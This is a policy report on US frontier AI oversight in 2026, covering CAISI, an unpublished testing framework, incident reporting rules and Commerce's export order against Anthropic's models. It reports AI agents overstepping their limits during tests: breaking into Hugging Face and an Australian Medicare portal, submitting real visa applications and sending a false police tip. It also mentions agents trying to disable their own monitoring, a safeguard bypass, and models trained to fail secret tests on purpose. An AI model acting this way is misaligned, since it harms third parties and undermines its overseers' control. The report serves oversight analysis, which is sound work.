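Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports while agencies put Trump's order into effect. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That can't be quite right, because the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both appeared after the reported pause. The pause seems to have been partial and did not cover at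 least some reports on Chinese models.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models may have become less informative. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained to Lutnick that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. The administration's own AI plan had called for CAISI to study these subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate.

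Senator Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, also had concerns. In June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not object to the NSA's role and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over temporarily. In the autumn, the centre changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

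CAISI's independence became an issue soon afterwards. The White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials to report to two of the president's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The move could give CAISI more influence over a scheme in which NIST has only a consulting role. Some people told the Associated Press that it might also bring CAISI more money. The center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But evaluators who report to a White House that also promotes the industry may find it harder to deliver bad news about an important American model, and the public may not hear about any bad news they do deliver.

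### The unpublished framework

The lead agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. The White House briefed companies on the framework on 4 August but didn't publish it.

Reports differ on how much the largest developers knew by then. Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. A day earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen an early version but not the final one.

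On the day of the briefing, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assessed models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, later urged the White House in a letter to release the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law on these issues.

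Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to it or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. That last question matters for Britain, whose institute tests many of the same models before release.

One developer, OpenAI, has publicly described taking part. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time. He called the review "productive" and said this kind of work with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. His account is evidence that the process exists and that a large developer can accept it, but it doesn't include the testers' findings, which neither OpenAI nor the government has to disclose.

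An earlier OpenAI release raises doubts about how voluntary these reviews are. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but the government asked it to start with a limited one. On 26 June, before the framework was ready, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, having told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

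The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounted to a licence. Two weeks before the request, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the think tank believes OpenAI saw this as a warning and agreed. The think tank is progressive and often criticises Trump. Nobody has published evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and companies often agree to reasonable government requests, particularly when they hope to win contracts.

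Still, this sequence does not look like an ordinary voluntary programme. OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked it to, then held back the wider release until those officials were satisfied. A smaller company with fewer lawyers might find it even harder to refuse. If the government will have this much influence over releases, developers need to know in advance what would satisfy it.

### Which parts should be secret?

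The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. Publishing its hacking tests would show criminals and foreign spies which techniques American officials fear most. Some of the tests might also rely on flaws that software makers haven't fixed.

Secrecy also makes the results more trustworthy. If the questions were public, they would probably end up in developers' training data, and a model could do well by remembering the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which has built a test with CAISI, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In this case, though, a developer may want its model to do badly. If it knew the tests and the threshold, it could train the model to fail those tasks while leaving similar skills intact.

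None of this justifies keeping the framework private. Constantin reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. The framework presumably covers how a company applies, what access it provides, how officials protect the model and how partners are chosen. An attacker would learn little from these rules, so the government could publish them and keep the benchmarks and thresholds secret.

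The people who most need the rules may not have them. Semafor noted that a company the White House didn't brief would have trouble deciding whether to take part. Most employees of AI developers also lack security clearances, according to the commentator on LessWrong, so engineers could be working toward a release without knowing what the government expects of it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert is in a position to catch the NSA's mistakes, because the agency helps set the standard and its director decides which models meet it. The federation wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experts, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the Pentagon, which the NSA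 is part of, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at standing up to the agency in a political dispute.

The choice of partners needs its own rules because early access to a powerful hacking tool gives a bank or software company an advantage over one without it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. That scenario is speculative, but without published criteria it would be hard to show that such a choice was improper. The federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what the partner does, after consulting the NSA and CISA.

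Some experts would go further and make at least part of the testing public. Taylor (2026), who set up the government centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for benchmarks that the public can see and interpret. CAISI's work on Kimi K3 suggests this is possible for some tests, since the browser benchmark was public and still separated the strongest models from the weaker ones. Public tests become less useful as developers train on them, so they would have to supplement the secret ones.

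The government could also publish a short summary after each release, saying how long it had tested the model, in which areas, and whether the developer had fixed the problems testers found. The summary wouldn't reveal any test questions, but customers would at least know whether a review had taken place.

### What a cyber-only threshold misses

The NSA's threshold doesn't account for biological risks, which aren't remote. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that could have contributed to biological weapons.

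CAISI looks at a wider set of dangers, listing biosecurity and chemical weapons alongside cybersecurity as subjects for its unclassified evaluations (NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In November 2026 it also asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what someone could do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

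The chemistry test that CAISI developed with Scale shows what a broader assessment might find. It contains 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the answers right on average, with the best scoring about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

CAISI can share results like these with a developer, but the results can't make a model "covered". A model with alarming chemistry scores and modest hacking skills would therefore not be subject to the 30-day access or the early release to trusted partners. Missing the early release may not matter, since it is designed for fixing software and pathogens have no equivalent patch. But the government would still want time to examine the model.

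The NSA's hacking threshold is more likely to miss specialised biology models than general-purpose ones. The best general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so one that is excellent at biology will probably also be good enough at hacking to reach the threshold. Specialised models trained on DNA or proteins may be unable to hack anything. Biden's order had a separate, much lower computing threshold for these models, and Trump's order has no equivalent.

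A hacking benchmark also measures what a model can do when told to, not what it will do unprompted. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the operation of physical equipment. An agent needs little hacking skill to do any of these, so a model well below the NSA's threshold could still cause such an incident.

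## Reporting incidents to the government

Testing before release can't catch everything, and several of the control incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 happened while developers were still training or evaluating their models. Officials rarely watch that work, so they learn about an incident only if the developer, the victim or an outside researcher tells them.

An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority that a certain kind of event has happened. Information sharing is looser. Developers, researchers and officials exchange safety lessons continuously and in all directions, as the workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explain. A reporting system needs firmer rules, which have to settle:

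- which events a developer must report;
- when the deadline starts to run;
- which office receives the report, and who else sees it;
- whether officials can use the report to punish the company that sent it;
- who tells the victims.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later published its findings and allowed an outside investigation.

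Anthropic's best-known incident did less damage but involved the government directly. A model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Instead, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported the incident itself.

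Another Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the message as spam, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), so no detective spent time on it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such episodes between July and October, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, who wrote the article, puts the true number above 80 and says about half reached an outside party. His firm sells protection against this kind of problem, so the higher figure deserves some caution. But companies can disclose only the episodes they have found, so the real total is probably higher than 30.

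### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Australian case shows how much a reporting deadline can help. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in a message to a general public inbox.

Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach. That would put the discovery at about 10 August, 53 days after the agent got in. The table shows when Australia would have heard under different rules, based on that date.

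| Rule | Latest date of notice | Days after the breach | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 September | 84 | – |
| 15 days from discovery | 25 August | 68 | 16 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 13 August | 56 | 28 |
| 24 hours from discovery | 11 August | 54 | 30 |
| Discovery within a week, then 72 hours | 28 June | 10 | 74 |

Even the strictest deadline would have saved only 30 of the 84 days, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Faster detection would have helped far more. If OpenAI found the breach later in August, the deadlines would have saved even less time.

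Detection mattered even more in Philadelphia, where Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip its model had sent on 18 July. The company told the police in early October, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would have sped that up by a few days at most.

A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that reviews its agents' logs once a quarter will discover fewer incidents, and discover them later, than one that reviews them daily, yet both could meet every deadline. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. They could also start the reporting period when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so that it could not delay its report by calling its inquiry "preliminary".

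OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and said it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished investigating. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. This could shorten the time between an engineer noticing something odd and senior staff deciding to notify a government.

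### What existing law requires

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when an agent breaks out of a test environment, but several laws come close. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
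| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A "serious incident", including serious cyber breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
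| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Subpoena, then possible court action |

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European code, a voluntary guide to meeting this duty, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

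Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. In 2025, CISA delayed its target for that rule to May 2026. The law is also written for organisations that are attacked. If a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the developer hasn't suffered a cyber incident in the usual sense, so the victim would normally have to report it.

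The rules on which incidents must be reported have so far mattered more than the deadlines, which attract most of the attention. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Even if New York cut its deadline to an hour, it might not receive a report of another incident like the Medicare case.

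The European duty to report incidents is broader, but its scope is uncertain. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and the Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the Act arguably didn't require a report, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the property damage may not have been serious. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

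### Close calls and uninstructed actions

American guidance already uses a wider definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October advice on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers cases where an agent breaches its limits without being instructed to, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they injured no one and compromised no system.

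The agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Reports of near-misses are useful because near-misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If five developers each report catching an agent trying to switch off its own monitoring, officials learn about a shared problem before anyone is hurt.

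GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, wants lawmakers to require developers to report near misses, including those that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. This would close the biggest gap in the state laws, which mostly require reports only after physical harm. GovAI also proposes that serious cases be investigated independently and that other developers be told what went wrong.

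The federal definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion would work badly in a mandatory scheme, because a developer often won't know during the first three days whether the agent misbehaved by itself or an outsider manipulated it. Researchers have good reason to separate the two cases, but a reporting duty should depend on what the agent did, and investigators can establish the cause later.

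### One event, several reports

Suppose an American developer's agent gets into a hospital group's network during a test and disrupts its emergency department, and a patient is injured. The agent also copies some medical records. If both companies are listed on the stock market and all the rules above are in force, the reports might fall due like this:

- within 24 hours: the developer tells a Californian authority if anyone else is in imminent danger;
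- within 72 hours: the developer tells New York, and the hospital group tells CISA;
- within two to five days: the developer tells the EU's AI Office, if the event counts as serious under European law;
- within four business days of deciding that the event matters to investors: each company tells the SEC;
- within 15 days: the developer tells California's emergency office;
- within 60 days: the hospital group tells HHS about the medical records.

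The developer would also be expected to warn the hospital, and the federal guidance calls for voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA. These recipients want similar facts in different forms, and their deadlines are counted from different moments. The engineers who know those facts are trying to stop the agent at the same time.

Cyber incident reporting was split among many agencies long before frontier AI. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. Companies complain about the paperwork, and there may be no agency that receives enough of the reports to notice when several attacks exploit the same flaw.

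A single intake point would let a company report once and leave the government to distribute the information. It could work in five steps:

1. The developer sends a short first notice through one website or telephone line, saying what happened, which model was involved, who may be affected and whether the event is still going on.
2. The intake office records the time and sends a copy to each agency with a legal duty or relevant expertise.
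3. A duty officer judges how serious the event is and picks one agency to handle questions, so the developer doesn't have to answer five sets of them.
4. The office checks that the victims know, and contacts them if the developer hasn't reached the right person.
5. The developer sends updates as it learns more, and each agency sees only the parts it needs.

Setting up the legal side is harder than building the website. A report to the intake office meets another agency's deadline only if that agency's law allows it. CIRCIA exempts companies that have already sent a substantially similar report to another federal agency, as long as that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. California's emergency office can likewise accept a federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict as the state's. The hospital case might then need two or three filings instead of six or seven, including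 a separate report to the EU.

CISA would be the natural agency to take incident reports, since it already receives cyber reports and knows the operators of critical infrastructure, and CAISI could help it assess what the model had done. The main argument against CISA is that it has lost about a thousand employees. A White House task force that lasts 120 days would be a poor choice, because companies need to know that the same office will still be taking reports next year.

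### What the Super Intelligence Force has promised

In October, the Force told AI developers to report incidents immediately. In its statement, the Force called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but didn't say how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that didn't report.

The reporting system that Michael is designing is meant to provide "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to a White House account quoted by CNA. It covers more than the federal guidance because it includes cases where people trick a model into misbehaving as well as cases where a model misbehaves unprompted.

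Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, citing the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). He also argued that an agent's independence does not excuse its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

Without a new statute, the administration's best chance of making incident reporting mandatory may be the Defense Production Act. Biden's scheme, since revoked, used the act to request information, and a demand for incident reports is also a request for information.

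Michael does not appear to have published a protocol by early December. The dates the companies accepted on 3 December did not cover incident reports. The White House was therefore demanding that developers report incidents "immediately", but there was no public definition of what to report and no dedicated place to send it. The voluntary guidance partly addresses this by naming CAISSI and the NSA as recipients.

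NIST is still working on the details. It held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on information sharing, evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Those responsibilities matter because if a bank's agent runs on OpenAI's model and misbehaves, the bank may have the logs while OpenAI understands the model, and each could reasonably expect the other to report.

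### Too many reports

A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm the government with trivial reports. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many may be harmless, such as an agent trying once to access a restricted system and stopping when it was blocked.

Suppose companies sent in 20,000 reports a year. If analysts spent one hour on each report and each worked 1,800 hours a year, the intake office would need about 11 analysts just to read them. If each report took a full day, the office would need about 89 analysts. CAISSI and CISA would struggle to find that many people who understand AI agents.

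Sorting the reports by severity would make the work manageable. Developers could report immediately when an agent reaches an outside party, evades human oversight or can't be stopped, and report near-misses monthly in a standard format. Software could then search the monthly files for patterns. If only 1% of the 20,000 events each needed a full week of an analyst's time, those 200 cases would take 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for four to five analysts.

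Companies would still have to decide which category an event belongs in, and some would be tempted to choose the milder one. Officials could check a random sample of these decisions each year, and the external auditors whom the Accord's signatories promised to hire could do some of the checking.

### Reports as evidence

A good report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. A cautious company may therefore send a short, vague notice that its lawyers have approved line by line.

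A law-firm commentary on the federal guidance in National Law Review already advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so they can keep the results confidential in court. This is sensible for a single company, but if every company follows the advice, developers will learn less from each other's failures.

GovAI proposes trialling a "safe harbour" to protect companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties, such as licence suspension, for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

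The system works partly because NASA can't punish anyone. The Super Intelligence Force would have a much harder time collecting candid reports, because the FTC's chair helps lead it and Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". CAISSI would be a better place to send reports of near-misses, since it has no power over companies, though developers may trust it less if its senior officials report to the White House.

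CIRCIA offers a model for more serious events. Government agencies generally can't use a report to CISA as the sole basis for action against the company that sent it, and plaintiffs can't use the report itself in court. They can still obtain the underlying facts in other ways. An AI law could likewise protect the report while leaving the company liable for the harm. The protection should not cover companies that knowingly hide an incident or keep running an agent they know is out of control.

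### Sensitive details and forgotten victims

A criminal could learn from a full incident report how to repeat the attack, and a rival could learn how the developer trains its models. A central store of such reports would be a valuable target for spies. Officials can limit the damage from a leak by collecting less information. The first notice needs to cover what happened and who is at risk, but the developer can keep the model's full logs until investigators need them. California already exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

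Incidents must not be kept secret from the people whose systems an agent entered. The four sets of rules in the table mainly concern telling governments, but victims can't change their passwords or check their records if nobody tells them about the breach. The federal guidance is written for developers and evaluators, and a TechRadar writer complains that it therefore overlooks victims. But under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them, although developers can ignore this.

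A useful rule would set separate deadlines for notifying victims and the government. The developer could send victims a brief warning as soon as it had good reason to think that an agent had entered their system, even if it didn't yet know why. An intake office with a list of security contacts at foreign governments could also have sent OpenAI's message to one of those contacts in Australia instead of a public inbox.

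Developers will sometimes learn of an incident after the victim does, or not be monitoring the agents involved at all. On 28 September the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack Canada's national archive in May and June. The behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently say whose agents were responsible. GovAI wants developers to make their agents easier to identify, which would help in cases like this.

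Incidents are harder to catch when they involve models that anyone can download, because a developer can't see what people do with copies running on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. A reporting duty on frontier developers alone would miss such a worm. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting, and California's law already requires a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. A federal intake point could take reports from hospitals, researchers and ordinary users through the same website that developers use.

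## Enforcing the rules

The Super Intelligence Force can warn a developer that hides an incident or ignores a dangerous flaw, but it cannot impose penalties itself. To go further, it has to persuade an agency to use powers that Congress gave that agency for other purposes.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What the agency can demand | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence requirement | Commerce Department | A risk that sensitive technology will reach dangerous foreign users | A licence before foreign persons get the technology | Doesn't cover Americans; may not cover remote use |
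| Contracts and supply-chain exclusion | Agencies that buy AI, above all the Pentagon | A dispute over terms, or a finding that the supplier is a security risk | New terms, or removal of the product | Affects only companies that want government business, directly or through contractors |
| Consumer protection | FTC | A misleading claim, or an unfair practice that harms consumers | Documents, testimony and changes in conduct | Usually no fine for a first offence |
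| Criminal law | Justice Department | Evidence of a crime, such as hacking | Evidence, then fines or prison after a conviction | Prosecutors usually have to prove intent |

In the first half of 2026, the administration used the first two against the same company, Anthropic.

### The export order of 12 June

Commerce's export-control bureau usually works through published rules, but it can also notify a single company by private letter that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers that might be involved in weapons work.

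Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reports that he required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice.

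Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and Americans could legally have kept their access.

The company's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

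In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The change let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but Fable 5 stayed offline (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

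By then Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Some of this built on work it was already doing. Still, Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing in Executive Order 14409 only ten days before Lutnick's first letter. Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, which went on to promise much of what the order had sought on a voluntary basis.

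### Competing accounts of the cause

Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says the government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie.

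Anthropic calls this routine defensive work. It says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

David Sacks described a much more serious problem. He said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

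Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. This claim comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the concern (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

Anthropic has published far more evidence than the government, but most of it comes from tests Anthropic ran itself, and the company had a great deal of money at stake. It says CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's findings accurately, Sacks's description was probably exaggerated. Officials could settle much of the dispute by publishing a summary of the bypass now that Anthropic has blocked it.

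The suspicion that Lutnick issued the order to punish Anthropic has also been hard to dispel. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. Neither fact shows that the suspicion is correct, but Lutnick could have eased it by explaining how Anthropic's models differed from the others.

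### Is a remote query an export?

Suppose a nurse in Toronto asks Anthropic's Fable 5, running on a server in the United States, to check a spreadsheet. If answering her counts as exporting the model to Canada, the US Commerce Department can require Anthropic to get a licence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats that as an export to India. But a "deemed export" requires a release of the technology, and the nurse never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

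Commerce would probably reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. They can send it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this.

The essay responds by comparing an AI model's answers to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can often work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the Commerce Department doesn't treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

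Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers "information necessary" to develop certain controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such a tool might itself be controlled technology. This could justify banning some answers to foreigners. It gives much less reason to cut off the nurse's spreadsheet requests, unless Fable 5's filters were too weak to tell the two kinds of request apart.

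Two other facts weaken Commerce's case. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. One of the provisions Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence uses by particular countries, such as China and Russia, but he restricted citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

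The order was easier to justify where foreign employees had direct access to the weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. But in those cases it risked shutting out some of the engineers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

No court ruled on whether Commerce's letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, and it is unclear whether that letter would survive in court.

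### Speed, proportion and a fair hearing

Speed is the best argument for what Commerce did. It acted three days after the release, and Anthropic complied within hours. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's case that officials who fear a bypass gives foreigners dangerous hacking skills should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. If Sacks was right about the bypass, a long hearing beforehand would have given attackers time to use it.

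The order looks much less proportionate if Anthropic was right. Hoefer distinguishes two tests for whether a model needs controls. Officials can act only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can act whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The first test keeps restrictions rare but requires deep knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to apply and allows earlier action, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

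The first test seems better for a ban this broad. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among the models that reproduced the Amazon result. Switching off Fable 5 would have denied a foreign spy little if he could do the same work with Kimi. But officials often won't know on the first day whether other models can do the same work, which is an argument for a very short emergency order followed by testing.

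An export rule was also a poor fit for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a foreign doctor in Boston would have lost access. If the safeguards had failed, it would have made more sense to require Anthropic to block the dangerous requests for everyone.

The procedure was worse than it needed to be, even given the urgency. The US Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something important from it. In a real emergency, the chance to respond can come afterwards, provided it comes soon. Anthropic got some verbal evidence, instructions for requesting a licence, and a letter that gave no specific reasons. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary rules on agency procedure and court review, so a challenger would mainly have to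 show that the Commerce Department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

Secrecy explains some of this, since officials couldn't safely publish a working method for getting around the model's safeguards. But they could have given Anthropic a written account in private, especially as the government had cleared the company for top-secret work. They could also have told the public what standard they were applying and what would end the restrictions.

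Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security argues that the Commerce Department may have to keep using private one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

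### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

The Pentagon had moved against Anthropic three months earlier for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the company kept too many restrictions on its model.

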